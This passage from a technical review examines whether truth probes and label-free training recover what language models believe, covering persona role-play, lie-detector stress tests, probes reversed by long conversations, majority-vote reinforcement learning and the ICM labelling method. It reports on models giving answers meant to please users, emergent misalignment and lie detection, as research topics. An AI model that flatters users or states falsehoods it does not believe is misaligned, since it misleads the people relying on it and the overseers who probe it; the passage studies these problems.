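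A model may also represent truth along several directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that some directions track truth across many subjects and others track it only within one. Burns's argument depends on how many different sets of answers the candidates give. Roger's datasets could not show this number because they did not compare one believer's answers with another's.

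### Truth, the model's belief and the speaker's belief

Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, a model usually gives the date as 1932, and the model is playing a character who insists on 1940. A probe for truth should pick 1931, a probe for the model's own belief should pick 1932, and a probe for the current speaker's belief should pick 1940. A label-free method cannot supply information the model lacks, so the best answer it could find here is 1932.

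Experimenters need a usable definition of "the model's own belief." In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use the *default belief*, the answer a model gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They check it by sampling five answers to each question. But the helpful assistant is also a character that developers train the model to play. Farquhar and colleagues remark that if a language model consists only of simulated characters, there is even less reason to expect it to store its own knowledge in a special way.

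The researchers also discard questions the assistant gets wrong, which is sensible because they want to know whether a probe recovers knowledge the model has. As a result, truth and default belief coincide throughout their test, so it can separate both from a character's belief but not from each other.

### Reading the truth while a model answers as Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) gave the earliest strong evidence that a probe can ignore the current speaker. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, using the same Alice-and-Bob design as EleutherAI's test of VINC, in which only Bob makes systematic errors. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if it equals the correct total with the first digit raised by one, so he rejects 45 + 32 = 77 and accepts 45 + 32 = 87.

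The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the AUROC gap each probe recovered between a floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method that used labels recovered 89 percent. When trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75 percent, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The activations therefore contained much of the information about the correct answer even while the model gave Bob's. The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes predicted the model's output instead of the correct answer.

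CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap on Bob's hard questions when it trained only on Alice's easy ones, but only 15 percent when it trained on all the examples, as its designers intended. The simpler PCA method fell from 54 to 36 percent. Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true", so reversed probes do not explain the drop. The full dataset added harder questions as well as Bob's prompts, so mixing the two characters may not explain all of it. Still, the result is awkward for methods whose main attraction is that they can learn from questions nobody has checked.

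The wording of the prompts made a large difference. With Mistral 7B, training on all the examples recovered 39 percent with CCS and 67 percent with PCA when every prompt ended by asking whether a statement was factually correct. With the standard prompts, it recovered 23 percent with CCS and 35 percent with PCA.

Alice is always right, so a probe that detects what Alice would say gets the same score as one that detects the truth. Fine-tuning taught each model both characters' answers, and the model might represent Alice's answer even when Bob is speaking. The experiment therefore separates the current speaker's belief from something more accurate, which could be either the model's own belief or Alice's.

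### What a reader knows and what a character believes

A *false-belief* story contains both the truth and a character's mistaken belief. For example, a woman puts milk in the fridge and leaves, and someone then moves it to the table. The reader knows that the milk is on the table, but the woman still believes it is in the fridge. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested language models on stories like this, which have long been used to test children.

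According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave such stories to Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B and trained linear probes on their attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. The models appeared to represent the reader's view separately from the character's. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs, including types of question the probes had not been trained on, so the models were probably using these representations.

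Because the two views have separate encodings, someone with labels can train a probe on the one she wants. Without labels, there are at least two informative features that training could pick out. However, the survey also reports that the reader's view is fairly stable when the prompt changes, while the character's view shifts even with changes that should not matter. If this held generally, requiring the same answer for paraphrases would favour the truth over a character's belief. That advantage could disappear in a more capable model, which might represent other people's beliefs just as steadily.

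### Playing a historical figure

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes a model's scores on a truth probe. They used 15 historical personas, including Darwin. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They trained the probe on labelled facts and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

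Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character examples per persona changed the model's answers much more than the probe's scores. The characters were convincing, and the model claimed the right identity in 98 percent of its answers. But the probe's scores for falsehoods that the persona would have believed rose by only 0.05. When the researchers challenged the model on these falsehoods, it defended them only 14 percent of the time.

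A more elaborate procedure had a deeper effect. It trains a model on a written description of a character's worldview and on the character's reflections about itself, and it raised the score by 0.124. The model then defended its false claims 62 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the model malicious more generally, which is called *emergent misalignment*. The score for falsehoods that excused or denied historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56 percent of the time. So training can change what a model believes by default, and the output of a probe that accurately tracked that belief would change too.

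The probe did not measure truth alone. After the fine-tuning on in-character examples, it gave the persona's falsehoods an average score of 0.43, almost halfway to true, and most of that score was there before the fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond partly to how plausible or likely a statement is. They also trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods a persona would have accepted from those it would have rejected, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This model therefore represents what an era believed and what is true as different features. But unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this is weak evidence about whether truth has a special form that a label-free method could recognise.

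### Conversations that reverse the probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a labelled probe on yes-or-no questions with known answers and found that telling the model it was "opposite day" could reverse the probe's readings. The probe had apparently learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true, so they trained a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, with labels that always followed the facts.

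The improved probe still failed after longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe remained fairly accurate on general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's subject it scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 78 percent to zero on questions related to chakras but only from 99 to 95 percent on general questions.

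The results were similar whether Gemma had produced the conversation or the researchers had replayed a script. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking, which a lasting change of belief would not cause. Science-fiction stories with similarly strange content had much less effect, so the content alone does not explain the reversals. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing.

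The researchers also tried CCS, which usually beat chance when there was no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's subject, and it was not reliably accurate even on the general questions. The effects were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in the 4-billion-parameter one, so the problem may be worse in larger models. The researchers tested only a few conversations. The one about chakras is better evidence than the question "Do you experience qualia?", which is a poor test of truth because the correct answer is disputed.

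### Belief, likelihood and obedience

A probe whose output matches a character's beliefs may be detecting something other than those beliefs. When a model playing a flat-earther writes that the Earth is flat, the statement fits the character, but it is also what the model is likely to write and what it was instructed to do. Von Klinski and colleagues designed tests to separate these possibilities.

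They collected 8,916 responses from three models, using 15 personas such as conspiracy theorists, medieval physicians and a Party member from *1984*. In the easier test, each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false answer followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the harder test, both answers followed the same persona prompt.

Two more tests used simple arithmetic. In one, the prompt gave the model a persona who privately held a false belief but did not have to express it. In the other, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The scores below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, all from probes that used labels. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 means that the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

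| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Private false belief | Wrong answer obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
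| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe almost always ranked the truth above a persona's private belief, but failed when both answers followed a persona prompt. It therefore probably didn't fail simply by tracking the persona's belief. Obedience is a better explanation, since the probe also scored 0.141 when the wrong answer obeyed the instruction. But on Gemma 4 31B, the same method scored only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt despite being nearly perfect on the separate tests for likelihood, private belief and obedience, so something else must have caused the failure there.

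Von Klinski and colleagues propose the probe in the bottom row. Its training data included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so it was trained to rank true answers above false ones even when the true answers were unlikely and disobedient. Its perfect score on obedience is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with persona prompts is more impressive, because its training data contained no personas. That score is the best evidence here that a model playing a character still represents the default belief in a form that a linear probe can read.

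This result is hard to reconcile with the reversals in long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on prompts that called for wrong answers, but it reversed anyway. Both studies tested Gemma 3 27B, but they asked different questions and took activations from different positions in the text. Von Klinski and colleagues also used only conversations with a single question and answer, and they leave gradual drift in longer conversations to future work. Running their method on the chakras conversation would directly test whether the default belief becomes unreadable there or the earlier probe missed it.

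Either result would concern probes trained with labels. If a label-free method's data included instructions to answer wrongly, truth and obedience would predict different answers, but a probe that tracked either one would satisfy the consistency loss. The probe in the bottom row learned to track truth over obedience because its labels marked the disobedient answer as correct.

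## Training runs rewarded by majority vote

Majority-vote training acts on a model's answers rather than its internal representations, and it often works on mathematics. Zuo and colleagues introduced *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) in 2025. It trains a model on the test questions themselves, using majority-vote rewards instead of the correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites their result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the most common of 64 sampled answers was right 66.4 percent of the time before training and 85.2 percent afterwards.

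The proofs for single questions imply that accuracy should have stayed near 66.4 percent. After training, even the model's individual answers were right more often than that on average, so training on some questions must have changed its answers to others.

Some gains of this kind probably have little to do with mathematical ability. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich et al., 2026) reports that TTRL raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024, a hard math competition, from 0 to 36.4 percent, with responses limited to 2,560 tokens. But in *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang et al., 2026), Qwen3-4B scored 38.9 percent on AIME 2025 before any further training, with extended reasoning switched on and a limit of 10,240 tokens. Before TTRL, the model in the first test may often have run out of tokens or failed to give its answer in the required format.

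A comparison with training on correct labels avoids this problem, because both kinds of training teach the format. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* calculates that TTRL gained 109 to 111 percent as much as training on correct labels did. That figure overstates TTRL's relative gain, because TTRL trained on the test questions while the comparison model trained on others. In four runs by Shafayat and colleagues, training on majority votes gained between 55 and 100 percent as much as training on correct labels. The lowest figure is for Qwen3-14B-Base, whose MATH-500 score rose from about 52 percent to 71 percent with voting and to 86.5 percent with correct labels.

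### Fewer different answers

A model can give more correct answers and still lose useful variety. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with TTRL on AIME 2025 and tested it on AMC, an easier competition. Training raised the chance that a single sample was right from 23.2 to 27.3 percent, but lowered the chance that at least one of 16 samples was right from 67.5 to 54.2 percent. On MATH-500, that second chance fell much less, from 86.4 to 84.8 percent.

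This loss limits later training. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces, so once the correct answer no longer appears in the samples, training can't reward it, even with perfect labels.

According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Shafayat and colleagues saw training on majority votes improve a model and then collapse. Yan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, a set of technical problems that require physics knowledge. With 32 samples per vote, accuracy rose from 10.1 to 14.5 percent and then dropped sharply. With 64 samples, it peaked at only 10.8 percent, so a larger vote did not prevent the breakdown.

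### Certainty about a wrong answer

A model that keeps giving different answers to different questions can still become certain of a wrong answer to each one. Liao and colleagues found that, before they added any check, the majority answer was wrong much more often on harder benchmarks. They also used TTRL to train a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies, and its accuracy fell from 52.1 to 48.6 percent.

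Hwang and colleagues tracked individual questions to see when training fixes the model's answer. They trained three models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, and counted a question as decided once one option reached a probability of 95 percent. In the runs they continued to 300 steps, 1,792 questions met this threshold, and no other option ever overtook the decided answer.

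The winner is also largely predictable. Before training, the researchers measured how an update to one answer would shift the scores of the others, then used those measurements to simulate the votes. Their forecasts beat a statistical model they had fitted to the actual outcomes, with a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) 0.057 to 0.084 lower. Like their formula, the forecast does not depend on which option is correct.

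Questions in these runs influence each other, but the influence has no built-in tendency towards the truth. When 64 questions shared the same parameters, the initial favourite answer won on 68 percent of them, compared with 83 percent when each question had its own run. Hwang and colleagues explain that questions that settle early keep pushing the others towards their own winning answers. Since every answer is one of the same ten letters, a chance win for "B" on one question can help "B" on others. Free-form mathematics problems don't share a set of answers in this way, which may be one reason the influence between questions did more good in TTRL. The experiments also left out written reasoning and trained only small add-on modules instead of all the model's parameters.

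### Why scattered errors cancel

Each training step adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and uses the sum to update the parameters that all the questions share. A question's gradient is the change in those parameters that would most increase the reward for that question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured how much of the change in the model's output for a question comes from that question's own gradient. In batches of 64 or 128 questions, the share was between 0.09 and 0.38 percent on two Qwen3 models, so a single wrong label has almost no effect on the model's output for its own question.

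The rest of the batch can even correct for a wrong majority vote on one question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had some correct samples but a wrong majority. The researchers estimated that the update from the batch's votes would still make correct answers more likely on 82 percent of these questions.

So the damage depends on whether the wrong labels push the parameters in a common direction. The paper compares the total update from the votes, $G_{\text{vote}}$, with the update that correct labels would give on the same samples, $G_{\text{correct}}$. It splits the first into two parts:

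$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{correct}}+E_\perp .$$

The number $\beta$ measures *shrinkage*, the fraction of the correct update that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage makes the step shorter, much as a lower learning rate would. The vector $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to the correct update and measures *misdirection*, which changes where the model goes. If $R_\perp$ is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{correct}}$, the cosine between the two updates is

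$$\frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+R_\perp^2}} .$$

A cosine of 1 means that the updates point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite.

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch follows from how vectors add. A hundred steps of equal length in unrelated directions lead only about ten steps from the start, because most of them cancel. A hundred steps in the same direction lead a hundred steps away. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of $B$ questions with a wrong majority, $s_e$ and $s_g$ the typical lengths of the errors and of the correct gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ the average alignment between pairs of errors and between pairs of correct gradients. Then

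$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

Suppose a fifth of the majorities are wrong, the errors have the same length as the correct gradients, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to the value the researchers measured on questions with a correct majority. The table gives $R_\perp$ for errors with no common direction and for errors with an alignment of 0.08.

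| Questions in the batch | Scattered errors | Coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

When errors are scattered, misdirection disappears as the batch grows, and a higher error rate only means that a larger batch is needed. The contribution from coherent errors grows as fast as the correct signal, so misdirection stays at or above $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$ however large the batch is.

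On mathematics, the vote's errors had almost no common direction. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between them was 0.0004 on questions with a correct majority and 0.0002 on the others, about the same as for random rewards. Errors can occur on questions with a correct majority because the researchers identified the usual majority from a separate set of samples. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on only 35 percent of the training questions. But on questions where some samples were right and some wrong, the update from the votes contained 98 percent of the correct update, and the cosine between the two was 0.97.

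### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

The researchers tested the role of coherence by corrupting correct labels in two ways. They used the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base each time, so only the choice of errors differed. In one version they flipped rewards at random. In the other they moved the reward from the longest correct responses to the shortest incorrect ones, which favours short responses on every question.

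They needed a fair way to compare the resulting updates. Even with correct labels, two batches of different questions give updates that agree only partly, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84 on the models they tested. The researchers therefore divided the questions into halves and calculated

$$c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

where $X$ is the cosine between the corrupted update on one half and the correct update on the other, $Y$ is the cosine between the two correct updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between the two corrupted ones. This estimates what the cosine would be with unlimited questions. As an estimate, it can come out slightly above 1.

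| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

With about 20 percent of the rewards wrong, random errors left the direction of the update intact. Its estimated cosine with the correct update was 1.011, with an interval from 0.969 to 1.059. When the same number of errors were chosen by length, the cosine was 0.287. With about 30 percent of the rewards wrong in this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

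A calculation explains the random column. If each reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, so the expected update is the correct one multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With a 20 percent chance of flipping, the expected update is 60 percent as large and has the same direction. Real majority votes behaved much like random flips, with estimates between 0.997 and 1.013 across five models.

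The damage from errors depends on their size and direction as well as their alignment. The errors of an off-the-shelf reward model were more aligned than those of the length rule, but its update still had a cosine of 0.982 with the correct update. A shared error does little harm if it is small, or if it lies mostly along the correct update and so mainly changes the length of the step. These cosines describe a single update from the untrained model, and nobody trained a model on the length-rule labels to see where it would end up.

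### Where the equivalence ends

The measurements leave out questions on which every sample is wrong. Correct labels reward none of those samples and contribute nothing to the update, so there is no correct direction to compare with. The vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers excluded 92 of 256 questions because all the samples had the same correct-label reward, and nearly all of these appear to have had no correct sample. When the researchers put them back, $R_\perp$ rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The noise-corrected cosine remained at 0.985, so these errors were scattered too. But questions on which the model firmly holds a false belief would also fall into this group, and correct labels would provide no signal against the belief there.

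Similar updates also don't guarantee similar models. After 20 steps, voting had raised the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while correct labels had raised it to 84.5 percent. The difference was much smaller for single answers, which improved by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct labels. Voting therefore mostly made the model more likely to give its preferred answer on the first attempt. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap in majority accuracy. A possible cause is that errors from successive steps pointed in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards. Over nine steps, this was enough to make the errors build up slightly faster than they would by chance.

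They trained only one model, for 26 steps, with two runs for each kind of reward. They acknowledge that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness, so results on other models might be worse. They also measured gradients on Llama models but didn't train any of them.

Their model also saw new questions at every step, drawn from a pool of 29,000, whereas TTRL usually reuses the same small test set. Liao and colleagues trained for 80 episodes on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. That is fewer than the 37 to 66 questions needed in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* for the part of the correct signal that questions share to overtake the part specific to each question. Repetition also lets each error accumulate, and the paper names this kind of training as a case where voting should fail. This difference helps explain why some runs locked in one answer while others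 repaired wrong majorities. The repaired majorities were on questions the model had not trained on, while Hwang and colleagues repeatedly rewarded the same questions until one answer won.

### Misconceptions and answers meant to please

Errors on mathematics presumably cancel because a slip in a geometry problem usually has little to do with a slip in a probability problem. But when a rival feature determines the majority answer and disagrees with the truth, it follows the same rule on every question, so the errors are coherent. Success on mathematics is therefore weak evidence that voting would work on questions with popular wrong answers, or on questions where a model tends to give the answer its user wants to hear.

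This is an inference. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts failure on widely shared misconceptions but does not test that prediction or discuss answers meant to please.

The inference is stronger when the model answers to please the user. Suppose each prompt contains the user's guess, and the model agrees with a wrong guess in 60 percent of its samples. The majority vote then rewards agreement on question after question, strengthening the same habit each time. If the model instead agreed in only 30 percent of its samples and gave the correct answer in the other 70 percent, the vote would weaken that habit.

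The effect on misconceptions is less clear, because their contents have little in common. The belief that people use only a tenth of their brains has no bearing on whether bulls hate red. Training on votes could strengthen each misconception separately, so that the model might become certain of both but its errors would be scattered. The errors would form a consistent pattern if the rewards also strengthened a general tendency to answer as people usually do. Sturgeon and colleagues found a direction for what a historical person would have believed, which shows that at least one model can represent something of this kind. Their finding does not show that rewarding popular falsehoods would push a model along that direction.

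### Repairs that use only the model's samples

One way to limit the harm is to distrust weak majorities. Standard training does the opposite. With GRPO, if a fraction $f$ of the samples earn the reward, each of them receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} .$$

Each winning sample gets a weight of 0.5 when the winning answer has 80 percent of the votes and 2 when it has only 20 percent, so training reinforces each winning sample four times as strongly when the model is less sure.

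Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5 percent of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that have less than 12.5 percent of the votes and come from responses in which the model was more uncertain than average. In a test on AMC, the penalised answers were almost always wrong.

With 32 samples per vote, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 8.4 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for TTRL. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL averaged 49.3 percent over five benchmarks and TTRL averaged 41.6. Most of that lead came from Minerva, where TTRL broke down. On the other four benchmarks, SCRL averaged 51.2 percent and TTRL 48.4. SCRL also preserved more of the untrained model's variety than TTRL did, but not all of it. When tested on AMC after training on AIME, the chance of at least one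 correct answer in 16 samples was 60.2 percent for SCRL and 54.2 for TTRL, compared with 67.5 for the untrained model.

RESTRAIN, a method by Yu and colleagues, spreads the reward over several answers according to their support and penalises responses with low consistency. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 38.0 to 51.0 percent across six benchmarks, while training with correct labels reached 51.4. On Llama-3.1-8B, Yan and colleagues report that RESTRAIN scored 16.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 40.0 percent on AMC, compared with 10.0 and 32.3 for TTRL. SCRL did better than RESTRAIN on AIME and worse on AMC.

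Both methods judge an answer by how often and how confidently the model gives it. That works when wrong answers are scattered or given with low confidence. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer had 45 percent of the probability and the right one had 40, SCRL would usually withhold the reward if the votes matched those shares. But if 90 percent of the samples gave the same wrong answer, as could easily happen with a shared misconception, SCRL would reward that answer in full.

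Rewarding only strong majorities can also lower accuracy. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5 percent with SCRL and 31.6 percent with TTRL. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower score to the model's limited knowledge of physics and to correct answers written in several forms, which split the vote and left too few majorities strong enough to reward.

### Repairs that run code or check a proof

An external check can reject an answer even when all the samples agree on it. Liao and colleagues add such a check to TTRL. A second language model reads each sampled solution and turns its calculations into a short Python program, which a computer runs. If the output matches the solution's answer, the solution counts as several votes, five in the setting that worked best. The answer with the most votes becomes the label.

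This method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though often by only one to three points. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8 percent with this method and 15.8 percent with TTRL. On the logic puzzles that TTRL had made worse, the researchers replaced Python with a program that solves logical constraints, and accuracy rose from 52.1 to 78.5 percent.

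When the second model judged solutions without running code, about half of the gain remained, with an AIME score of 18.3 percent. The checks were also unreliable, since for two of the three models, fewer than 40 percent of the solutions that passed were correct. But the published accuracy figures imply that only about a fifth of all their solutions were correct, so passing the check roughly doubled the chance that a solution was right. This explains why giving passing solutions extra votes worked better than discarding everything that failed.

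The check can also miss coherent errors because the program follows the solution's own reasoning. It can catch a wrong multiplication more easily than a misreading of the question. If most samples misread a question in the same way, their programs could all confirm the wrong answer.

The stage at which the tool is used also matters. When Liao and colleagues let the model run code while it solved the problems and kept a plain vote on the results, performance fell. Failed or badly written programs added errors, and the vote could reward those errors.

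JURY-RL, by Chen and colleagues, uses a stricter check by seeking a proof of the majority answer in Lean. On the training problems, 84.5 percent of the answers the check accepted were correct, compared with 75.9 percent for a language model acting as judge. It accepted fewer of the correct answers, 88.0 percent compared with the judge's 96.1 percent. Most of the wrong answers it accepted presumably came from questions that were translated unfaithfully into Lean.

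The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general tasks. The "proof only" version gives no reward when the majority is unconfirmed, because it leaves out both the penalty for that majority and the signal to the other answers.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
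| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof only | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Full JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Correct labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The full method matched correct labels on average, but another comparison in the study makes the smaller differences hard to trust. Chen and colleagues tested a version that rewards the majority answer whether or not Lean accepts it. By their formula, this is the same reward as plain majority voting. Yet it averaged 28.3 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 34.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, 4.4 and 7.3 points below plain voting. They attribute the gap to the harm from rewarding unverified answers, but plain voting rewards those answers too. Unless the two versions differed in some other way, the gap reflects how much training on votes can vary between runs. JURY-RL's lead over plain voting on the same two models was smaller, at 2.8 and 2.5 points.

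Correct labels for a few chosen questions are another source of outside information. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to find questions whose outcome is still open before training, and labeling those. A label can most easily change the result on such questions because neither leading answer has much of an advantage. The same rule would skip questions where a wrong answer starts far ahead, as a popular misconception might.

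## Reward models trained on labels that agree with each other

Majority voting needs answers short enough to match, so it cannot score two different replies to a request for advice, but an *agreement-based reward model* can. Researchers build one by having a language model judge many pairs of replies, selecting a set of judgements that are consistent with each other, and training a reward model on that set. Wen and colleagues call their method for selecting the judgements Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). They used it on the sudoku, blog-post and poem comparisons.

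### How ICM scores and searches

ICM gives every example $x_i$ a label $y_i$, true or false, and scores the whole labelled set $D$ by

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

The sum is the mutual predictability. ICM computes each term by putting all the other labelled examples in the model's prompt and measuring the probability the model assigns to the remaining label. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$, initially 50, sets the balance between mutual predictability and $I(D)$.

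Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and the other is about whether it is more harmless to write correct code or to cheat on a program's tests. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Labelling | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
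| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.95 | −0.21 | None |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.80 | −0.89 | None |
| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | 0.30 | −4.82 | None |
| All four claims are true | 0.97 | −0.12 | Two pairs |

Only the penalty for contradictions counts against labelling everything true, and it is weak. Each contradictory pair is counted twice, once in each order, so it lowers $U$ by 2, about as much as a 4 percent fall in the probability of one label. Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ left many contradictions, so the algorithm also repairs them directly.

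CCS cannot distinguish a labelling from its reverse, but ICM often can, because the model assigns higher probability to labels that use "true" and "harmless" in their ordinary senses. This tendency comes entirely from pretraining, not from the constraint.

There are too many labellings to check, so ICM builds one up:

1. Label eight examples at random.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the current labels.
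3. Resolve any contradiction by trying the consistent alternatives and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, keep it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and the number of steps so far.

The search takes two to four steps per example, and its result depends on where it starts. When Wen and colleagues began by labelling every example, either at random or with the model's unaided answers, the search often got stuck in a poor solution. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

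### What the benchmarks can separate

The table gives the accuracy of CCS probes and of Llama 3.1 models that learned from different sources of labels. The GSM8K results come from the 8-billion-parameter model and the others from the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |
| One human annotator per pair | – | – | 65.5 | – |
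| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Majority vote of GPT-4o samples | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| None (CCS probe) | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |

TruthfulQA is the most informative of these tests because its questions invite common misconceptions. A method that always settled on those misconceptions would have scored badly, but ICM came within about a point of the score obtained with correct labels.

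However, correct labels had leaked into the method. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) that ICM's constraint on TruthfulQA required two answers to the same question to share a label whenever the answer key gave them the same label. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the key gives London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label. The constraint allows only "all true" or "all false", so a model that marks London false because it is a capital gets all four right.

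The leak does not explain the whole result. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA was only moderately worse without the constraint. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried *bootstrapping*, the method Canavan and colleagues tested, which repeatedly prompts a model with its own labels. Even without a constraint, each round brought accuracy closer to that of correctly labelled prompts. So models do not always learn popular errors. But the web text that Llama learned from also contains many corrections of those errors, so a model that predicted a well-informed person's answers would do as well as one that tracked the truth.

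The gender task provides better evidence against one kind of human simulator. A model that reproduced the annotators' judgements would have scored about 60 percent, and ICM scored 80. The human figure comes from 100 test pairs, so it is uncertain by about ten points either way, which is too little to explain the difference. But ICM may have contributed little to the result. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75 percent from the same model without giving it any examples, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported about 65. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that different prompts explain part of the discrepancy.

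Accuracy on Alpaca cannot show whether a model judges quality or predicts human approval. The correct labels are the majority votes of four people, so a model that perfectly predicted the majority's preferences would score 100 percent, whether or not the preferred replies were better. ICM's lead over a single annotator's labels shows that it predicts those preferences better than the annotator's labels do.

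Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The model learned more from ICM's labels. The researchers suspect these labels are closer to the model's own idea of correctness. If so, the remaining mistakes are coherent errors, meaning they follow a pattern. On these tests, the pattern in the labels was evidently close to the truth.

ICM did no better than guessing on the poem task. The rule about the sun was an arbitrary preference that nobody could have inferred from a request to pick the better poem, so the task does not test whether ICM would learn a salient alternative instead of a truth the model knows.

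### An assistant judged by another reward model

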